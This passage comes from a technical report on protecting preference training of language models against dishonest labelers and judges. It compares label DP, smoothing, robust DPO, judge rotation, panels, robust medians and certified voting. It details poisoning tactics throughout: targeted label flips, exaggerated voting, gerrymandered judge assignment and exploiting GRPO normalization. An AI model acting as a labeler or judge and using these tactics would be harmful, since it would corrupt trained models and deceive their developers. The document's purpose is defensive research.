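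Their bounds use two constants besides c(ε). The first is γ = 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B), where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. It measures how flat the sigmoid can become, since a flat sigmoid makes labels less informative. The second, ξ, measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered feature direction. With n labels, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, the distance between the estimated and true weights is with high probability at most of order

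- [α + c(ε)/√n] / (γξ) if corruption comes first
- [c(ε) · α + c(ε)/√n] / (γξ) if randomization comes first

The term with √n is sampling error, which shrinks as the trainer collects more labels. The term with α doesn't shrink with more labels if the dishonest share stays the same. When corruption comes before randomization, this term doesn't contain ε, so randomly flipping more labels doesn't reduce it. When randomization comes first, the term is larger by a factor of c(ε). As in the poll, this is because changing a label after randomization changes its corrected value by c(ε), whereas changing it before randomization changes the corrected value by 1 on average.

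Without the assumption that comparisons cover every direction, the corruption terms become √α and c(ε)√α. These bounds measure the error by its root-mean-square effect on the comparisons in the dataset. For example, if only one labeler judges a topic that makes up a share α of the comparisons, an error of size 1 on that topic has a root-mean-square size of √α, which is 22% for α = 5%.

These bounds are weak limits on influence. Because the feature differences have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d for d features, so α/ξ is at least dα. With B = 1, the factor 1/γ is about 5.1, and no two allowed weight vectors are more than 2 apart. If we ignore the unknown constant, the bound for 1,000 features exceeds that maximum distance, and so limits nothing, once the adversary controls more than about 0.04% of the labels. The comparison between the two orders is more useful than the size of either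 bound.

The extra factor c(ε) appears in both RLHF and DPO because both reduce to the same logistic regression, but the two need different data. For RLHF, Zhou and colleagues analyze a pessimistic trainer, who scores each policy by the least favorable reward weights that are still plausible given the labels. The data then only have to cover the policy used as the standard of comparison. Their DPO bound requires data that cover every policy in the class, because DPO makes no such allowance for uncertainty. The pessimistic trainer also needs an upper estimate of α, because the set of plausible weights must be wide enough to allow for corruption.

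They also tested the order effect on GPT2-large, a small language model. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer, and labeled the cautious answer as better. They trained GPT2-large with 10% of the labels corrupted, then had a Llama 3 70B model compare its answers from before and after preference training.

| Privacy setting | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, randomization first |
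|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| ε = 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The standard deviations across five runs were about 5 points at ε = 1 and just under 3 at ε = 0.5, so only the gap at ε = 0.5 stands out from the variation between runs. The simulated adversary chose labels at random and made them wrong. At ε = 0.5, this leaves about 40% wrong labels if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last. The experiment is therefore evidence that order affects general quality, but it doesn't test a labeler with a particular goal.

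Zhou and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the extra factor of c(ε) on the corruption term is unavoidable when the data cover every direction, partly because it is unavoidable when estimating an average. They suspect that without that coverage, a better analysis or method could reduce the factor to √c(ε).

### What one reversed verdict does to the gradient

Label smoothing and noise correction both change how strongly a verdict pulls on the model, in opposite directions. As before, let h be the expression inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, so that σ(h) is the model's predicted chance that response y₁ beats response y₂. For each of the losses considered here, the gradient from one pair has the form

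(σ(h) − t) · ∇h

where ∇h is the gradient of h with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves σ(h) toward the target t, which depends on the verdict.

With the plain loss, t is 1 after a vote for y₁ and 0 after a vote for y₂. With label smoothing, the factor in front of ∇h after a vote for y₁ is (1 − s)(σ(h) − 1) + s · σ(h), which simplifies to σ(h) − (1 − s). The target t is therefore 1 − s after a vote for y₁ and s after a vote for y₂.

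For the noise-corrected loss, let q = 1/(1 + e^ε) be the chance that randomized response flips a label. The loss is

[(1 − q) · (loss on the label) − q · (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2q)

The same calculation gives targets of (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and −q/(1 − 2q). At ε = 1 these are 1.58 and −0.58, the weights from the poll. Reversing a verdict changes the training step by the gradient of h multiplied by the difference between the two targets.

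| Loss | Target after a vote for y₁ | Target after a vote for y₂ | Change from reversing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − s | s | 1 − 2s |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 | c(1) = 2.16 |

The last row applies in full to a labeler who controls the label after randomization. If the trainer randomly flips the labels instead, reversing the raw verdict changes the average noisy label by only 1 − 2q, or 1/c(ε). This cancels the factor of c(ε) in the last row, so the average change is 1, as with the plain loss.

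If the trainer flips labels but doesn't correct for it, the average loss on a pair is (1 − q) times the loss on the verdict plus q times the loss on its opposite, which is the smoothed loss with s = q. At ε = 1, uncorrected flipping is therefore the same on average as label smoothing with s = 0.269, but it also adds random noise.

Smoothing weakens honest labels just as much as dishonest ones. In the poll, smoothing with s = 0.1 changes the average target for A from 60% to 58% if all labelers are honest, and from 57% to 55.6% if the dishonest labeler is included. This reduces the dishonest labeler's effect from 3 points to 2.4, but it also reduces A's lead over an even split, when all labelers are honest, from 10 points to 8. Because both fall by a fifth, overturning the majority still takes one-sixth of the labels.

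Smoothing alone also provides no differential privacy. It has the same average effect as uncorrected flipping, but it lacks the randomness the guarantee depends on.

The effect of a flip is even easier to predict for log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study these policies in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Here ∇h is β times the feature difference between the two responses, so reversing a given label shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the current weights are. A similar identity holds for linear reward models. In neural networks, the shift changes as the model learns.

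A constant shift lets an attacker add up the effects of many flips before training starts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses the shift for defense, to find the pairs whose labels could do the most damage and remove them or reduce their weight.

It also leads to an influence cap that requires no added noise. Suppose the trainer adds a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the summed DPO loss, where θ_ref holds the reference model's weights. Yang and colleagues use this penalty and assume features of length at most 1, so one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. At the optimum for honest labels the gradient is zero, and after k flips its length there is at most 2βk. Because the penalty makes the objective curve upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction, the new optimum lies within

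2βk/λ

of the old one. Label smoothing multiplies this limit by 1 − 2s.

For example, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 per label in the dataset, a labeler with 2.5% of the labels can move the weights by at most 0.5. This changes the odds between any two responses to a prompt by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The cap covers every label the person supplied, even on a topic that nobody else judged. However, the penalty also keeps honest labels from moving the policy far from the reference model. In this example, all the labels together can move the weights by at most 10. The argument for the cap also relies on the policy being log-linear and does not extend to a full neural network.

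### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Label smoothing and noise correction both have named versions for DPO. Developers use them mainly against honest mistakes, where the noise is already in the labels and the trainer adds none. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzes both methods, assuming that every label has the same known chance q < 1/2 of being wrong.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), a method credited to Mitchell, is DPO with label smoothing at s = q. One derivation starts from the probability of a noisy vote for y₁, which is (1 − q)σ(h) + qσ(−h). The negative logarithm of this mixture is the exact loss for noisy labels. cDPO instead minimizes the average of the two separate losses with the same weights, which is never smaller than the exact loss. The average of the cDPO loss over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels, so the method is biased.

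Robust DPO (rDPO) removes this bias by using the noise-corrected loss. For log-linear policies whose data cover the features well, it needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as it would with clean labels, or 25 times as many at q = 0.4. Randomized response requires the same increase. More generally, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proved that rDPO's error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels. Zhou and colleagues later improved this to the square root and showed that when a strategic adversary corrupts the labels, rDPO has an error that more data cannot remove.

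Compared with plain DPO, rDPO raises the weight on ∇h by q/(1 − 2q), and cDPO lowers it by q. A wrong label therefore produces a larger update in the wrong direction under rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so updates still go in the right direction on average. That argument works for mistakes scattered at random, but not for a labeler whose wrong votes all concern the same topic.

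Such a labeler is like someone who skips the randomizer. The trainer assumes that a fraction q of this person's votes are random errors and amplifies the votes to compensate, although every vote is deliberate. Each vote has 1.25 times the influence it has under plain DPO if the assumed q is 0.1, and five times if it is 0.4. A developer who chooses rDPO because of the word "robust" may therefore increase a dishonest labeler's influence. The settings in TRL, a software library for preference training, make a related mistake easy because the developer enters rDPO's flip rate in a field called "label_smoothing".

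The rDPO loss also has no lower limit on a single pair. Its target for σ(h) is above 1 or below 0, so σ(h) can never reach it, and training keeps increasing the margin even after the model agrees with the label. In the linear theory, a limit on the length of the weight vector prevents this growth. In a large network that can fit each pair separately, opposing labels on similar pairs or early stopping must prevent it instead.

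### The limit that smoothing does set

Plain DPO has a similar problem when every label on a pair favors y₁. The best h is then infinite for any β above zero, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer constrains the policy. A single dishonest labeler can easily produce such unanimity on a neglected topic.

Smoothing stops this growth. Let p be the true chance that a labeler prefers y₁. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, show that the smoothed loss is smallest when the model predicts

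p + s − 2ps

When the labels are unanimous, p = 1, so the prediction stops at 1 − s and the margin h stops at ln((1 − s)/s). With s = 0.1, the limit on h is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the trainer sets s to the flip rate of randomized response, the limit is exactly ε.

How much this restrains the policy depends on β. Because h is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses relative to the reference model, the limit on that change is ln((1 − s)/s)/β.

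| Smoothing s | Pull of each label, 1 − 2s | Largest change in odds, β = 1 | Largest change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 99-fold | about 10²⁰-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 9-fold | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 2.3-fold | about 4,800-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.5-fold | about 58-fold |

At s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the log-odds can change by about 22 nats (natural-log units). This is enough to make the policy nearly always prefer a response that the reference model almost never gives to the alternative. Limiting the change in the odds to tenfold at β = 0.1 would take s ≈ 0.44, which leaves each honest label with about 11% of its normal effect. The limit also applies to the labelers as a group, so a thousand honest labelers who all agree can move the margin no further than one dishonest labeler can.

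Adaptive smoothing can remove the limit where it matters most. Huang and colleagues propose smoothing more where the model's predictions often disagree with the labels and less where they usually agree. This makes sense for honest labels, since a consistent verdict is more likely to be reliable. But in their idealized analysis, smoothing falls to zero when labels are unanimous, and the prediction can again approach 100%. A labeler who is the only judge of a topic and always votes the same way would look reliable.

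*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) adjusts labels for the worst plausible error in the preferences. The method starts from an estimate of how many people would prefer each response and trains against the worst shift in that estimate, within a limit that depends on its uncertainty. The limit is large for an even split and zero for an estimate of 0% or 100%. A single binary verdict per pair always gives 0% or 100%, so the method then reduces to plain DPO unless the trainer smooths the labels first. If s and the robustness parameter are both 0.1, unanimous labels push the prediction to about 80% instead of 90%. At β = 0.1, the log-odds can then change by about 14 nats instead of 22, which still multiplies the odds more than a million-fold.

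These limits apply only to pairs that labelers compared, but training on a pair also changes the model's other responses. In a log-linear policy, if two unlabeled responses differ in the same features as a training pair, but three times as strongly, their margin is three times as large. A labeler who pushes the training pair's margin to its limit of 2.2 can therefore push the unlabeled pair's margin to 6.6.

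## Proofs about judge rotation, panels and medians

Judge rotation can add opposing votes on a topic that would otherwise have only one judge. Suppose 20 labelers share the work and the trainer assigns each comparison to one of them at random. A dishonest labeler who cares about one company gets about 5% of the comparisons that mention it. If there are ten such comparisons, the chance that this labeler judges more than half of them is about three in a million. If there is only one, the labeler still has a 5% chance of deciding it alone.

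Rotation limits one labeler's influence only if the judges themselves rotate. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training toolkit for tool-using agents, draws the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the policy can't learn to tailor its outputs to a single wording. If the same model answers every prompt, one labeler still supplies every score.

### A small share of the labels can move the policy far

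Rotation among k labelers limits each to about 1/k of the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this does not limit the damage one labeler can do. They analyze Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each labeler's reward weights separately and then picks the policy with the highest total reward.

Suppose there are ten labelers and the method accepts weight vectors up to length 9. Nine honest labelers give response A a reward of almost 1 and response B a reward of 0. The tenth labeler's true rewards are 0 for A and a tiny ε for B. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, but the tenth labeler pretends to care about it as much as the method allows. The estimated total is just under 9 for both responses but slightly higher for B, so the policy always gives B, and the real total falls from almost 9 to ε.

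The labeler only has to vote for responses with the irrelevant feature nearly every time to tell this lie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing a response 73% of the time implies a reward gap of 1, and choosing it 99.99% of the time implies a gap of 9. A very consistent labeler can therefore outweigh nine moderate ones.

Pooling the votes before fitting the rewards would prevent this failure, because A would still get about 66% of the votes. But one labeler can still have a large effect on a policy trained on pooled votes when the honest labelers are divided. Suppose the nine honest labelers' votes split evenly between two responses and the tenth labeler always votes for the same one. That response gets 55% of the votes, which puts its fitted reward ahead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.05, this multiplies the policy's odds of giving that response over the other by exp(0.2/0.05),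 or about 55. If the reference model gave the two responses equally often, the trained policy gives the dishonest labeler's choice about 98% of the time.

The shift in the odds has no fixed limit when honest labelers nearly agree. If one labeler in ten lowers a response's vote share from 99.9% to 89.9%, its fitted reward advantage drops by 4.7, which lowers the policy's log-odds by 94 nats at the same β. The response that honest labelers prefer would usually still win, but a developer could not state a cap on the shift in advance.

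### When rotating scores does cap the shift

Suppose instead that k judges give each response a score between 0 and R, and that the trainer draws a judge at random each time the policy produces a response. The average reward for a response is then s̄(x, y), the mean of the k judges' scores. From the closed form of the best KL-regularized policy,

log[π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)] = log[π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [s̄(x, y₁) − s̄(x, y₂)]/β

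One judge can change the mean score of each response by at most R/k. The worst case is a judge who raises one response and lowers the other, so the log-odds change by at most

2R/(kβ)

For R = 1, k = 10 and β = 0.05, this is 4 nats, a factor of about 55. With 40 judges instead of 10, it is 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7.

The bound matches the 2Δ/β guarantee of Zhang, Shi and colleagues with Δ = R/k, but covers all of one labeler's labels instead of a single label. The same factor limits how much one judge can change the odds of any set of responses. With ten judges, one could raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to at most 55 in a million, or from 1% to at most 36%.

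The trainer has to draw a new judge each time. If one judge gives all the scores for a prompt throughout training, the limit for that prompt is 2R/β, or 40 nats.

The bound also fails if the trainer fits a reward model to the judges' output and optimizes the policy against that model. One judge's labels can then change a response's fitted score by more than R/k, because the model extrapolates from other responses. In the earlier example from Zhang, Shi and colleagues, a fitted linear reward gave a per-labeler exponent of 419 with 40 labelers and β = 0.1, whereas averaging scores between 0 and 1 directly would give 0.5.

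Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt breaks the bound too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses it with AI judges and eight responses per prompt. Standard GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose nine honest judges score all eight responses equally, and a tenth gives one response 1 and the others 0. The favored response's mean score is only 0.1 higher than the others', but its advantage is 2.65. With a thousand judges, the gap would shrink to 0.001 and the advantage would still be 2.65. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge model on several rewards, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. If a trainer did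 this with judges' scores, a judge whose scores barely varied would count as much as one who used the whole scale.

A group whose responses all get the same reward provides no learning signal, so a judge who always finds a difference gains extra influence. Suppose each group is scored by one judge, and honest judges give tied scores to half of their groups. A dishonest judge who scores 10% of the groups and never gives tied scores then accounts for about 18% of the groups that affect training.

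### One judge per item or a panel of three

Rotation can also assign several judges to each item and keep the majority verdict. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the usual argument for this in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, which is that when a paper has three reviewers, two honest ones can probably overrule a dishonest one.

The argument is incomplete because a panel also puts the dishonest judge on more items. In a pool of 20 with one judge per item, a dishonest judge decides 5% of items. With panels of three, the judge sits on 15% of panels but decides the result only when the two honest members disagree. If honest judges disagree at rate q, the dishonest judge decides 15% × q of all items. Panels therefore reduce the dishonest judge's influence only if q is less than one-third, and this threshold is the same for any pool size.

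Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement depends on how much better one response is than the other. The table gives the share of items that one dishonest judge in 20 decides, assuming honest judges make independent errors.

| Reward gap | Honest judge picks the better response | One judge per item | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
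| 3 | 95% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Panels therefore protect better against a dishonest vote in clear cases but slightly worse in close ones, where such a vote is hardest to detect. They require three or five verdicts per item. AI judges can share errors, so the independence assumption may not hold for them.

The benefit comes entirely from the majority rule. If the trainer uses the share of votes as the training target, a dishonest judge moves the target by one-third on 15% of items. The average shift over all items is then 5%, the same as with one judge per item.

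Two colluding judges sit on the same panel of three for 1.6% of items and always decide the outcome there. Exactly one of them sits on the panel for another 26.8%. At a reward gap of 2, the pair decides about 7.2% of all items, compared with 10% when each item has one judge. The agreement rate at which panels start to help rises from 66.7% to 68.6%.

Purely random panels ignore expertise, which is a problem if only some labelers can judge medical or legal answers. The algorithm of Jecmen and colleagues lets an organizer cap the probability that each reviewer gets each paper. It finds the assignment probabilities that best match expertise to papers within those caps, then draws an assignment from them. The caps hold even if a reviewer misstates their interests. On data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR conference on machine learning, capping every probability at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible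 match quality. A 50% cap is loose for panels of three, since as few as six judges could share all the items on a topic. By comparison, drawing each panel uniformly from 20 judges gives each judge a 15% chance of getting any item.

Capping each reviewer's probability of assignment does not directly control how often two colluders are assigned to the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues prove that imposing arbitrary limits on pairs is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Their method can efficiently keep reviewers from the same group, such as one institution, off the same paper. A trainer could use it to keep AI judges built on the same model off the same panel.

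### Control over who judges what

All of these calculations assume that nobody manipulates the assignment. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study a dishonest collector who assigns honest judges to items. The collector knows the judges' past judgments but not their current ones, and must keep each judge's workload and the number of judges per item fixed.

The choice of who judges which pair can reverse majorities by itself, even when everyone votes honestly. In the smallest case covered by the proof, 27 people each have a fixed ranking of three responses. If everyone judged every pair, each pair would come out 15–12 in favor of the same overall ranking. If each person instead judges only one pair, with nine judges per pair, the collector can assign people to produce either a 7–2 majority for the overall ranking or a 6–3 majority against it, separately on each pair.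 The collector can therefore also make the majorities circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The limits were tighter on real data. Liu and colleagues solved 120 optimization problems on DICES, a dataset of judgments about the safety of chatbot responses, knowing everyone's answers. The target was unreachable in 29. In the 87 reachable cases that required any change, reaching the target took between one and two new assignments for each label an attacker would have had to flip.

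They also trained models on the chosen judgments. In one DICES design, 104 people judged three responses each. The model flagged 15.6% of new responses as unsafe when the assignment ignored past judgments, and 72.4% when the collector used past judgments to seek more "unsafe" verdicts. In three other designs, the difference was only 5 to 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval for one of them included zero.

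In a second task, 48 people rated hazards in road videos. Models trained under upward and downward steering differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. To steer the models, the collector needed to know which kinds of videos each person rated unusually high or low. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled that information within each person's history.

Fixing half of the assignments by a public rule that did not depend on judgments cut the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points, with the same number of ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also reduced the gap on the videos, but showed no clear benefit on the chatbot data. These results favor drawing the whole rotation at random, or at least preventing anyone with a stake in the result from controlling it. Label DP does not protect against this because the collector never changes a label.

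### Medians across labelers

Averaging limits a labeler's influence only when the scores have a fixed range and enough judges score each response. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) that neither the mean nor the ordinary median puts a fixed limit on one voter's effect when voters score only some of the items. A median can keep one extreme score from pulling the result away from the other scores, but if a dishonest voter is the only person to score an item, the median is whatever score that voter chooses.

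Their remedy pulls the median toward a default score of zero. For each item, it picks the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − scoreₙ|

where the sum runs over everyone who scored the item. The slope of the first term rises at a rate of 1/L, and one voter contributes a slope between −1 and 1. Removing a voter therefore moves the result by at most L, and replacing that voter's score moves it by at most 2L. The limit holds for any score, however extreme, and for any number of other voters. Removing F voters moves the result by at most F × L.

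With L = 0.1, an item that one voter scores at a million gets a final score of 0.1. The drawback is that it also takes many honest voters to overcome the default. If they each give an item a score of 1, ten of them are needed to bring the final score to 1.

If a trainer used these scores as rewards and reached the exact KL-regularized optimum, replacing one labeler's scores would change the log-odds between two responses by at most 4L/β. Limiting this change to 1 nat at β = 0.05 requires L = 0.0125, so a response would need the agreement of 80 labelers to get a score of 1. A developer with a few dozen labelers could still use the method, but even unanimous opinions would have a reduced effect.

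The full algorithm of Allouah and colleagues also adjusts for voters who use different scales. Their proof that it recovers a unanimous preference requires more than

(8/L) · (largest score gap / smallest nonzero score gap)²

voters per item. With L = 0.1 and a gap ratio of 10, this is 8,000. They leave open whether a better method could achieve the same protection with fewer voters. A trainer can also apply the idea of a median to whole models, by splitting the data by labeler and letting separately trained models vote.

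### What a labeler can gain by lying

Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two labelers to show why ordinary methods fail to do this. Labeler 1 cares only about feature 1, and labeler 2 only about feature 2. Response A has 0.5 units of each feature, while response B has 0.75 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 against B's 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike feature 2, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises labeler 1's actual reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

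The researchers then prove that removing every such incentive can greatly reduce the average reward. In the worst case, no strategyproof method can achieve more than 1/k of the best possible average reward for k labelers. They treat responses as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three candidates and never rewards lying, one voter must be a dictator.

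Suppose that each of ten labelers has a different favorite response worth 1 to them, and that all ten share a second choice worth almost 1. Each labeler gets almost nothing from any other response. Following one dictator gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 10. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. The loss depends on disagreement, so following a dictator loses no reward if all the labelers want the same thing.

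To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and allow labelers a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's reward weights and a range of plausible values around it. It takes the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible medians.

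The main assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. A labeler who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight does not change the sign of the median. Language may not satisfy this assumption, since making an answer more thorough usually also makes it longer.

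With n labels per labeler and d features, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is of order κ√(d/n), where κ is larger when that labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most order

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here κ* measures how well each labeler's data cover the best policy. The factor of k in the second term makes the guarantee demanding. If κ* is 1 and constants are ignored, the second term becomes as small as the first only when n reaches k³. For 40 labelers, that is 64,000 labels each.

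The median also limits one labeler's influence less when the other labelers are evenly split. If accurate estimates show 30 honest labelers liking a feature and 10 disliking it, one more labeler cannot change the result, but if the honest labelers split 20 to 20, one more labeler decides whether the policy maximizes or minimizes the feature.

### Deterministic labels

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled RLHF already removes the incentive to lie if rewards are linear and the model faces the same mix of pairwise choices in use as in training. They prove that, under these conditions, pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected reward as picking a labeler at random for every question and following that person's choice.

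If labelers always vote for the response they prefer, this procedure is strategyproof, because a lie could only make the model choose the labeler's less preferred response more often. Rotation that gives each labeler the same share of every kind of question produces a random dictatorship, in which each labeler in effect decides that share of the questions.

When labels are noisy, labelers again have an incentive to exaggerate. A labeler who honestly prefers a response 73% of the time can gain by voting for it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labelers in this setting always gain by exaggerating, and that they always gain more by exaggerating more. The difference from the strategyproof case shrinks exponentially as honest labelers become more decisive.

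This is consistent with the 1/k limit, because a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable reward when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences the researchers examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

The assumption about how people use the model matters more. A chatbot usually gives one of many possible answers, and with a small β it strongly favors the one with the highest reward. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how labelers can then gain by lying, because standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how many comparisons it wins against all the others.

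Suppose five labelers compare four responses. Three rank A first and B second, two rank B first and A second, and all five put C and D last. A wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 12. If one of B's supporters falsely votes for C and D over A, A drops to 11 wins and B comes first, so that labeler gains by lying even though every label is deterministic.

### Damage without gain

A saboteur can do harm by voting sincerely, even under a perfectly strategyproof method. If one labeler in ten always votes for the worse response and the other nine always vote for the better one, the random dictatorship of Wojtowicz and colleagues picks the worse response 10% of the time.

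Approximate strategyproofness can permit much more damage because it limits only the liar's own gain. In the ten-labeler example at the start, the lie makes the other nine lose almost all of their reward but gains the liar only ε, which can be as small as we like. A guarantee that nobody can gain more than ε by lying allows this outcome.

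## Certificates computed for trained models

The caps proved so far are fixed before training and must hold for the worst-case data. A certificate is computed after training. The trainer builds many models, has them vote on an output, and uses the margin to calculate how many labels or labelers could have been different without changing the winning output. A certificate can protect an output much better than a general bound can if the models agree strongly, but it may give no protection if they are divided.

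### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues built the first certificates of this kind for poisoned training data, using the same random flips as randomized response. Their technique is called randomized smoothing. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier, noting its prediction for one input, and repeating this many times. The smoothed prediction is the class that wins the most runs. In a two-class problem where the winner gets a share p of the runs, changing up to

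r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))]

training labels cannot change the smoothed prediction. The proof measures how much the noisy datasets differ before and after the attack. Changing r labels creates a KL divergence of r(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) between the two distributions of noisy labels, and a majority of size p can only be overturned by a divergence above −½ · ln(4p(1 − p)).

If q is the flip rate of randomized response, the formula becomes

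r = [c(ε)/(2ε)] · ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

| ε | Labels flipped | Labels covered at p = 90% | At p = 99% | At p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 102 | 323 | 783 |

At ε = 0.1 and p = 99%, the group rule for label DP would guarantee the same majority against only 39 changed labels, compared with 323 for smoothing. The group rule is weaker because it multiplies the probability bound by the full factor e^ε for every changed label, even though the effects of independent flips partly cancel. Smoothing's larger number applies only to the vote over many runs, so a developer who flips the labels once and trains a single model gets only the group rule's guarantee.

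Even so, the certified numbers of labels are small for a prolific labeler. A 99.99% majority at ε = 0.1 covers 783 labels, not enough for someone who gave 800, and few training tasks would produce such a majority with 47.5% of the labels flipped.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training thousands of models by fitting a linear classifier with least squares on fixed features. The classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could bound the effect of random flips with a formula instead of sampling. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 flips. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of test images under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, it was provably correct on half the test images for up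 to 175 flips. The best noise levels were low (q = 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on Dogfish) because more noise made the votes too close.

### One vote per shard

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into disjoint shards instead of adding noise, trains one model on each shard, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Changing a label affects only the shard that contains it, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. So k label changes cannot alter the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

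The argument makes no assumption about how the models learn, so it works for deep networks. It also starts from the labels the trainer received, including any dishonest ones. If an output has a large enough lead and at most k labels are dishonest, replacing those labels with honest ones would not have changed the output.

The certificate holds only if a label does not affect which shard its example enters. If it did, reversing the label could move the example to another shard and change two votes. Levine and Feizi therefore assign shards using only the images. They also fix the order of the training data and the random seeds, because chance differences between training runs could change a vote without any attack.

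With S shards, no certificate can exceed S/2, so large certificates require many models that each see few labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70% with 50 shards to 45% with 1,000 when each model learned only from the images in its own shard. The loss was much smaller when all the models shared features learned from the unlabeled images:

| Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips covered for half the test images |
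|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

The last figure is more than twice the 175 flips from smoothing. Preference training resembles the version with shared features, because every shard can start from the same pretrained language model and use its own labels only to adjust that model.

### Turning the count of labels into a count of labelers

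The trainer can make these certificates count labelers by putting all of one person's labels in the same shard. That person can then change only one vote, whether they gave one label or 800, so the same formula applies.

Suppose 40 labelers supply the data for 20 shards, two per shard. On some output, 13 models vote for one option and 7 for another. One dishonest labeler can reduce this to 12–8 at most. Two can reduce it to 11–9 if they are in different shards, but only to 12–8 if they share one. Three in different shards could produce a 10–10 tie, so the result is safe against any two labelers, or any three if ties go to the original winner.

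This protects a topic that only one labeler judges, which random flipping cannot do. That labeler controls only one of the 20 models. The other 19 have no labels on the topic, so they vote based on their starting model and what they learned from other topics. But an honest specialist has equally little influence. If only one labeler can recognize dangerous medical advice, 19 of the models never learn from that person's labels.

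Rotation can destroy the certificate if the trainer forms shards by prompt. A labeler who judges 50 randomly assigned prompts has labels in about 18 of the 20 shards on average. Even a unanimous 20–0 vote tolerates changes to only nine shards, so no output is certified against this labeler. Four labels have a 73% chance of landing in four different shards, which is enough to reverse a 13–7 vote.

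The trainer can combine rotation with sharding by rotating prompts among labelers and then forming shards by labeler. Rotation helps because it gives each shard a mix of topics. Copies of one AI judge must go into the same shard, so if a single judge model labels everything, there is only one shard and no certificate.

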